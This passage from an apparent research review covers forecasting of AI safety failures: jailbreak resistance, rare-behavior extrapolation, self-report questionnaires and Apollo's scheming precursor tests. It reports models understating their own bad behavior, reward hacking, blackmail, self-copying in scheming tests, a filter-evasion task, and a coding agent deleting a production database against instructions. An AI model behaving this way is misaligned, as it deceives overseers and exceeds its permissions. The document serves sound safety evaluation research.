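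Results from human attackers so far give little support for forecasting a model's resistance to attack from its capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only 9.7% of the variance in resistance, so knowing a model's score would reduce the typical forecasting error by about 5%. Panfilov and colleagues had found that capability explained 83% of the variance in the targets' vulnerability. But that calculation left out the four early Llama models, and the targets ranged from very small models to OpenAI's o3. Such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely.

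AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But jailbreaking became harder. Experts needed 10 minutes to get biological information from one system and more than 7 hours to get it from another released six months later. AISI attributes this more to the developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate programs that monitor conversations, than to the models' general ability.

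Variation within a single model supports that explanation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's MMLU-Pro score is the same in both cases. Davies acknowledges a slight tendency for more capable models to resist better, but expects attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defenses improve.

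Human red-teamers were still succeeding in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring, Davies' team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking advice after about six hours. That is close to the 7 hours in the earlier biology test, but the tests covered different subjects and probably different safeguards.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models using an automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many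 universal jailbreaks.

The measured success rate of red-teaming can fall while experts still succeed, because the rate is based on a fixed number of attempts and experts can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Stronger models may therefore make red-teaming slower and more expensive long before they make it ineffective.

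### What a clean test leaves open

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary users, who make far more attempts than any red team. A model that passes 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about three million failures.

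For *n* clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that a billion queries would produce no more than one failure on average, a developer would need about three billion clean tests. After only 1,000 clean tests, the expected number of failures in a billion queries could be as high as three million, but it could also be three thousand or zero, because a clean result is consistent with all three.

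### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. Because a model's answers to the same query vary, each query has an *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a single answer will show the unwanted behavior. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000, a single test would almost certainly show a refusal, but the query's elicitation probability is 0.0001.

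In a large set of queries, most of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecaster therefore needs to know how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, makes this possible. For a wide range of underlying distributions, the average of many independent values tends toward a bell curve, and the largest value tends toward one of three families of distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of values raises the expected maximum by the same amount.

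Elicitation probabilities can't rise by equal amounts forever, because they can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score with no upper limit:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

In the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* is then a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative. (These are different constants from those in the capability-gap relation.) The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is therefore

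*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The forecaster fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, calculates *Q* for a larger *n*, and converts the score back into a probability. The forecast follows a power law, so −log *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

The table below shows an invented case in which a developer tests 1,000 queries. The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts. The exponent of 10 halves at each step.

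| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 (1 in 100 million) |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10^−1 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−0.5 (32%) |

If the developer had taken only one answer per query, the test would have shown no failures more than 99% of the time. That result would be consistent with anywhere from none to as many as three million failures in a billion queries. If the fitted line holds throughout, the average failure rate is about 6 in a million, or about 6,000 failures in a billion queries. The forecast also implies that some queries will routinely cause failures, and a developer could try to find and fix these before release.

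The extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the second row had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1% instead of 10%.

Jones and colleagues assumed that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training. The theory does not guarantee this, so the main evidence for the assumption is how well it forecasts.

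### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each, and Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the results for larger sets. To save compute, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a keyword in it, which they could calculate directly without generating thousands of answers.

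The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the method fits a line to only the top ten. The table shows the average errors converted into factors, so a value of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extrapolation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
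| Chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

The extrapolation was much better than the baseline but still rough. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 47, so some of the rest missed by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A low forecast could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

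In a smaller experiment that came closer to real red-teaming, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual result, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any query would elicit the information more than half the time. At 100 answers per query, though, even a 1,000-query test requires 100,000 answers.

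The method also worked for behavior that no attacker was trying to cause. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for jobs such as sales or medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions with one power-seeking or self-preserving option. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller when none of the test instructions had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

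Another experiment used the forecasts to plan automated red-teaming, in which a developer with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. It was right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

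None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this only requires extending the line somewhat further on a logarithmic chart, but checking the forecast would take a billion test queries.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer answers

Later research has reduced the number of answers needed to estimate a single query's elicitation probability. If a query elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary answers have only about a 5% chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate probabilities this small from 500 answers. The evaluator generates answers from a less safe copy of the model, where failures are common, and then corrects for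 the difference. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method requires the evaluator to be able to modify the model.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviors from the model's answers alone. The method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an answer over 1,000 words, 10% of those produce one over 3,000, and 10% of those produce one over 10,000. The chance of an answer over 10,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator can estimate each step from a modest sample. The paper applies the method to 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations, but it measures excessive length and repetition, not dangerous content.

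Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and changing that model substantially changed the estimated probabilities. They therefore advise using the results to compare models under identical conditions, not to estimate how often users will see a failure.

### When attackers, safeguards or queries change

Every forecast in this section depends on future queries resembling the tested ones, but attackers have a reason to send different ones. Panfilov and colleagues found that better attack methods raised the success rate at a given capability gap, so a forecast based on older methods can be too low. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. If 1% of queries came from attackers and caused failures 1,000 times as often as normal queries,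 the overall failure rate would be about 11 times the forecast.

New safeguards cause the opposite error, making forecasts too high. A monitor that blocks most harmful answers lowers the chance that a query will succeed without changing the model's MMLU-Pro score. The old elicitation probabilities no longer apply, so the developer has to measure them again with the monitor running. The riskiest queries may also be different ones.

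The most direct way to avoid unrealistic test queries is to use real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took conversations between users and earlier ChatGPT models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Among kinds of failure whose rate changed by at least half after release, this method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

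Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model did about as well overall as the forecasts did. The worst forecast was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so in this case the change in users' queries mattered less than the setting in which the model answered them.

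Replaying conversations also tends to miss the rarest failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance. That wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have, because no earlier conversation would have used that tool.

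## Questionnaires and self-reports as forecasts of behavior

The forecasts in the previous section required many test queries or a large store of real conversations. Asking a model how it behaves requires much less data. A personality questionnaire takes a few hundred short answers, and a direct question about one behavior takes a single answer. Such answers would be especially useful to developers if they could replace long agent runs.

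### How a questionnaire becomes a trait score

Many personality questionnaires for people measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for each trait. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate how accurately each statement described them, from 1 to 5. "I get chores done right away" counts toward conscientiousness and "I break rules" counts against it, so the evaluator reverses the second rating, turning a 2 into a 4. A model that answers 5 and 2 therefore averages 4.5 on these two statements.

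A language model does no chores, so the score of 4.5 shows only how the model describes itself. Even in people, self-reports predict behavior poorly. According to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), they correlate at only about 0 to 0.20 with behavioral measures of the same quality, such as self-control.

Some researchers rewrite questionnaire statements to suit a chatbot. In the Google study *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned them into statements about advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that upset people should do so. The researchers dropped statements that had no equivalent, such as one about sweating when anxious, and kept 155 of the 260.

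Instead of asking about traits, an evaluator can ask the model in how many of 100 situations like the one described it would show a given behavior. The answer is a percentage, so the evaluator can compare it directly with the rate that a test measures.

### Models' forecasts of their own behavior

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested direct questions of this kind on nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking (here, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points), use of forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts by agents, such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline help desk and measured how often the model broke the airline's policy and how often it transferred the customer to a human. The paper tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models. Each frontier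 model ran once with reasoning and once without, and these runs counted as separate entries, for twelve in total.

Each evaluation covers a range of situations, which in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on each subject, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. A good forecast predicts higher rates for the subjects where the model gives in more often. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between forecast and measured rates across situations for each model, then averaged over models and evaluations. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and scored the forecasts once on the rest.

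The table shows nine of the fifteen methods they compared.

| Information given | Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations | The model, choosing where it is likelier to act | 0.22 |
| The model's results in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
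| The model's results in other situations | A different model | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 reduces the typical forecasting error by only about 3%, and one of 0.53 reduces it by about 15%.

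Measurement noise explains little of the weakness of self-forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in each measured rate, and excluded cases where behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict. A typical self-forecast from the exact items reached 27% of that maximum, while the average of other models' behavior reached 69%.

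With the exact items, questions about AI agents in general predicted behavior slightly better than questions about the model itself, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval limits any advantage of asking about the model itself to about 0.03. Each model's answers about itself also correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The simplest explanation is that models have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave, and use that knowledge whichever question they get.

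Self-knowledge can help only where models differ. Other models' results predicted factual accuracy at 0.83 and reward hacking at 0.89, so self-forecasts could add little. But for breaking airline policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and other models' results did not predict it (−0.09). Self-forecasts from the exact items still reached only 0.11, though the model saw only the start of each task, so the low figure may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation.

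After accounting for other models' behavior, self-forecasts from the exact items still had a small correlation (0.12) with the model's own behavior, mainly in demographic bias and sycophancy. This could be self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that general knowledge missing from the other models' average would produce the same correlation.

### What the average of other models can and can't forecast

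The average of other models' behavior is a demanding baseline because it requires no questions to the new model. It does require someone to have already run the expensive evaluation on other models, so a developer can use it for free with an established evaluation but can't use it with a new one.

Forecasting each model's result as the average of all the others also can't show which model is safest, because it always reverses their order. Suppose models A, B and C give in to pushback on 10%, 20% and 60% of law questions. The forecasts are then 40% for A, 35% for B and 15% for C. The same averages could still predict correctly that all three models give in more often on law than on mathematics.

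Blandfort and Pawar's correlations all compare situations within one model. A correlation of 0.53 would therefore help a developer decide which situations to test first, but not which models. Likewise, the correlation of 0.04 for self-reports doesn't by itself show that self-reports fail to rank models.

### Flattering answers

The models also understated their bad behavior, with self-reported rates averaging 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The gap was 42 points on PropensityBench, which tests whether models use forbidden tools. There, every model gave the same unqualified denial for every situation.

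On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts about "you" were 15 points lower than those about AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the model saw the exact items. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, forecasts about "you" were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

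*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in games where a player's own gain conflicts with other people's interests. Models' answers in separate preference tests suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their choices in the games did.

The bias in self-reports ranged from 2 points on reward hacking to 42 on PropensityBench, so adding 19 points to every forecast would itself cause large errors. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The average absolute error was 27 points for the general question, compared with 25 for self-reports. On reward hacking, the general question overestimated the rate by 31 points.

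Models may answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, but answer a question about how often AI agents do it with an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents. More detail could also make the denials stronger. When the researchers explained that the reward-hacking test counts wrong answers chosen for points, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%.

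### Larger models and extra training

Self-reports from more capable models were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, though the 95% interval (−0.12 to 0.17) leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, the accuracy of self-reports rose somewhat with scores on the MMLU knowledge test (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance. Reasoning improved the item-based forecasts of two of the three frontier models, and it improved their forecasts about AI agents in general even more.

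Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own behavior, using records of each model's answers to a separate set of questions. The models learned to predict their bias toward "yes", meaning how much more often they endorse a behavior when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. On 40 kinds of question withheld from training, the correlation between prediction and behavior rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for a Gemma model and from −0.17 to 0.72 for a DeepSeek model.

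The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. A Llama model's bias shifted about five times as much as the Gemma model's. A model trained on a record of its earlier behavior may therefore describe how it used to behave, and retraining it on new measurements could change its behavior again. The skill was narrow, since the models' forecasts from exact items on the nine evaluations didn't consistently improve.

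### Asking about a specific behavior

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that self-reports often fail because researchers ask about traits that are too broad. In people, Big Five traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior, but stated intentions correlate with the intended behavior at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore wrote questionnaire items based on the theory of planned behavior, which links an action to the person's attitude toward it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. A Big Five item might describe the model as cautious, while one of the new items says that it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

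The study tested 11 models on four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and another task measured sycophancy by putting pressure on the model to agree with others. A third task, labeled honesty, measured how well a model's confidence matched its answers and how that confidence changed when the model was questioned. The fourth tested implicit bias. Each model did each task about 54 times, with different sampling settings, system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) and versions of the questionnaire. The correlations compare runs of the same model.

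| Task | Questionnaire in the same conversation | Questionnaire in a separate conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. On the first three tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The correlation for implicit bias was negative, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. An evaluator who knew about the reversal in advance could still use the answers as a forecast.

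Giving the questionnaire and the behavioral test in separate conversations is a better test of a forecast than giving them in the same one, since ordinary users don't begin with a questionnaire. The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for their behavior was only −0.02. Answering the questionnaire first had apparently changed the behavior it was supposed to predict, because a model that has just rated a policy tends to follow it without being asked.

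Of the 11 models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a set of 30 fictional characters to play made their self-reports more stable between conversations but didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Big Five predicted behavior poorly because its questions are broad, but this can't explain Blandfort and Pawar's result, because Blandfort and Pawar also asked about a specific behavior. The studies largely agree on sycophancy when the questionnaire is given in a separate conversation, with correlations of −0.07 and 0.03 between self-reports and behavior. The studies measured different aspects of honesty. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models lie under pressure, and self-reports had a correlation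 of only 0.08 with this behavior.

The studies also differ in what they compare. Kocielnik and colleagues' correlation of 0.53 for honesty means that when a change of settings alters a model's self-report, its behavior tends to change too. That could help an evaluator choose between two system prompts. It doesn't show that a model can predict which topics or situations will cause it trouble, the ability Blandfort and Pawar tested.

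Much of the remaining disagreement about what the correlations mean comes from the choice of baseline. Kocielnik and colleagues compared their results with zero, with the Big Five and with typical results for people, but not with forecasts from other models' behavior under the same settings. If a system prompt makes most models act more confident and describe themselves as more confident, their self-reports will correlate with their behavior, but another model's results might forecast the change just as well. The correlation would still be useful to a developer who had no results from other models.

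### Ranking models by what they report

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models to see whether self-reports can be used to rank them. They used their rewritten statements to produce 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Telling the user to book counts as impulsive. The models answered each request 20 times in their own words, and another model identified which action each answer recommended.

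To compare behavior with self-reports, the researchers used only requests on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed. When nearly everyone agrees, a model may give the obvious answer, whatever its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is weaker evidence against self-reports than it appears, because the two scales have no common midpoint. The researchers designed the requests as difficult choices, and a generally cautious adviser could recommend the impulsive option in more than half of them. A more serious problem for forecasting is that the self-reports often failed to rank the models correctly on each trait. The paper concludes that self-reports poorly predict behavior. Google's summary, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld,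 Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), refers more cautiously to "potential limitations". The study also measured behavior through the models' advice, and a model that tells a user to book the trip might not book it when acting as an agent.

Human personality traits might describe the differences between models poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this possibility with a 100-item questionnaire designed for language models. Across the 25 models, self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with AI judges' ratings, so the raters were detecting real differences that the self-reports did not reflect. Verbosity was the only trait on which self-reports and behavior agreed. This is the most direct evidence that self-reports rank models poorly,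 and it suggests that changing the questionnaire's vocabulary won't solve the problem.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales between opposites, such as competent and incompetent, and compared the answers with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. GPT-5.0's profile most resembled those of ethical, helpful characters such as Data from *Star Trek*, while one Qwen model's resembled Macbeth's.

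The researchers also measured how coherent each profile was. They predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using how traits go together in the fictional characters, and correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. Twelve models, nearly all of them closed, scored between 0.76 and 0.87, while the ten open models scored below 0.5.

A coherent self-description can still be wrong. Prama and colleagues contrast the models' claims to be knowledgeable and careful with reports of invented legal citations and of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, against its instructions. But they didn't measure the 22 models' behavior, so the study can't show whether self-ratings correlate with failures. Incident reports can't show this either, because widely used products will have more of them. When nearly every model rates itself as knowledgeable,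 that rating also can't distinguish between them.

A model's self-reports can also be accurate when its coherence is low. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.04 for coherence, but it was one of the two models whose self-reports still predicted behavior in Kocielnik and colleagues' separate conversations.

### Giving a model a personality

Fitz and colleagues changed the personalities of five models by telling them, before each question, to respond in a way that matched a description. The description for low conscientiousness included "extremely irresponsible", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". The researchers used the IPIP-NEO questionnaire to check that the descriptions worked. Descriptions of low, medium and high levels of a trait moved its score toward 1, 3 and 5, respectively.

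Low conscientiousness reduced scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points in GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama 4. It also substantially reduced their general knowledge scores, so part of the drop was probably due to worse test performance in general. A combination of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism reduced scores on a test of everyday moral judgment by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama-3-70B, but reduced their general knowledge scores by less than 3.

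These results show that a prompt can change both a model's questionnaire score and its behavior, but not that an unprompted model's score predicts its behavior. Alcohol makes people drive worse, but a breath test won't show which of ten sober drivers is the most dangerous. Similarly, an instruction to be extremely careless can make a model careless, even if the small differences in how unprompted models rate themselves don't predict how they behave.

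A prompt that changes a model's self-report doesn't always change its behavior to match, either, as Kocielnik and colleagues found with their fictional characters.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about system prompts. Many companies use a system prompt to give a model a name and a personality before offering it to customers. A safety score measured without that prompt may not apply to the product, so Fitz and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests with prompts that give the model harmful personalities.

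## Small behavioral tests as early warnings

A model's description of itself can be wrong, so evaluators may prefer to observe its behavior in a simpler or shorter situation than the one that concerns them. A precursor test measures a simpler skill that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model could hardly deceive its developers without some ability to reason about itself and about what other people know. An evaluator might skip the harder test of deception for a model that lacked those abilities.

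### Apollo's back-test

*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) examines whether precursor tests would have justified skipping harder ones. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, built the precursor tests in May 2024. They covered self-reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In December 2024 it published the harder tests, which test directly for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines people to pursue a goal.

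In one self-reasoning task, the model has to write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter scrambles the word. The model must notice that something is changing its text and remove the word from the filter's list. The easy version explains the filter and names the file to edit, the medium version suggests trying out the phrase first, and the hard version gives no hint. In a theory-of-mind task, the model orders supplies for a gender reveal party. It has to read the doctor's email and delete it so that the user doesn't learn the baby's sex early.

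In the scheming tests, the model has a goal and finds information showing that its developers or users want something else. One test gives it a chance to copy itself to another computer. Every version includes an instruction to achieve the goal at all costs, and the easy version adds a suggestion that the model copy itself if its developers' goals differ from its own.

Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. The precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a general capability index, but the scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412. With 22 models, the 0.412 figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.71. If general capability were the only thing the two sets of tests had in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412). Using the precursor scores to forecast the scheming scores would then reduce the typical error by only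 6%.

For an early warning, whether the alarm would have gone off in time matters more than correlation. Apollo therefore set two thresholds, a precursor score that would set off the alarm and a scheming score that would count as dangerous, and looked for models that crossed either one. The table shows how this works for four invented models, with the alarm threshold at 0.3 and the danger threshold at 0.1.

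| Model | Precursor score | Scheming score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | Correct alarm |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | Miss |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | False alarm |
| D | 0.10 | 0.00 | Correctly no alarm |

Two models are dangerous and the alarm misses one, so the miss rate is 50%. Apollo tried ten values for each threshold, giving 100 pairs at each difficulty level. Some pairs had few misses, but often for a trivial reason. If hardly any model scores above 0.85 on the scheming tests, an alarm for such models has almost nothing to miss. Misses were common among the more useful pairs, where the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

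The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for forecasting the easy scheming tests, but the hard ones were useless or even misleading. A hard precursor test often depended on a single unusual insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't think to check whether something was altering their output, so they scored zero, as weaker models did. The hard precursors were also no easier than the corresponding scheming tests, so a model could pass a scheming test before it passed the precursor.

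Apollo says its scheming tests measure a mix of capability and propensity. This could explain some false alarms, since a model may be able to scheme but not inclined to. It doesn't explain the misses, because a model that schemes successfully must be capable of scheming.

Apollo recommends trying to build a direct test of the dangerous capability before settling for a precursor. It also encourages other evaluators to back-test their own precursors, which developers' safety policies often rely on. Apollo describes its analysis as less rigorous than a published paper, says that both sets of tests could be much better, and warns against drawing broad conclusions. Two plausible precursors failed here, but others might work. Even the modest success of the easy tests may overstate their value, because Apollo could see afterward which scheming tests were the most predictable.

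### When a tendency can be too weak or too strong

Apollo's precursors measure skills, and more skill never makes a model less likely to pass. A propensity, however, can cause failure when it is either too strong or too weak. A model that is too willing to guess gives confident wrong answers, while one that is too cautious withholds answers it knows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends item response theory by giving each question an ideal band, a range of propensity levels that lead to success.

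Suppose a question offers a model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. On a scale of risk aversion where 0 is neutral, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The probability of success is

P = sigmoid(*k*(*θ* − *l*)) × sigmoid(*k*(*u* − *θ*)) / sigmoid(*kr*)²,

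where *θ* is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *r* is half its width. The first term falls when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second falls when it has too much. Dividing by the last term makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope is *k* = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *a* is the question's discrimination. Narrow bands get a steeper slope, which keeps the probability at the limits close to one half.

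In the example, *r* is 2. If *a* is 1, *k* is about 1.65. For a model with a risk aversion of 1, the formula gives 0.999 × 0.5 / 0.93, or about 0.54. Other levels of risk aversion give the following results.

| Risk aversion | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

The researchers estimate a model's propensity by finding the value of *θ* that makes its successes and failures most likely. If a model succeeds on this question and on another with a band from −1 to 3, the estimate is 0, the middle of the overlap. If the upper limit goes to infinity, a model can't have too much of the propensity, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model for capabilities.

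Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each, so that failures would mostly reflect the propensity and not a lack of skill. They used seven system prompts to shift the models' propensities, ranging from a strong bias in one direction to a strong bias in the other. The models came from six families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o, whose correlation for seeking company was only 0.60.

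The propensity ratings improved forecasts on other tasks only slightly, and the forecasts remained weak. The researchers collected 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, and used each question's ADeLe capability ratings to forecast whether a model would get it right. The average AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding ratings for how strongly a question encourages a model to answer beyond its knowledge raised the average to 0.694, and adding the other three propensities didn't raise it further.

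Using six established benchmarks, the researchers compared forecasts for new questions from familiar benchmarks with forecasts for a benchmark they had withheld entirely. Adding propensities made almost no difference to the AUROC on the familiar benchmarks (0.0015), but raised it by an average of 0.019 on the withheld one, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The paper reports that propensity and capability together forecast better than either alone, but its main comparisons are with capability alone. These comparisons test forecasts of which questions a given model will answer correctly, so they don't show that a propensity score can rank models by safety.

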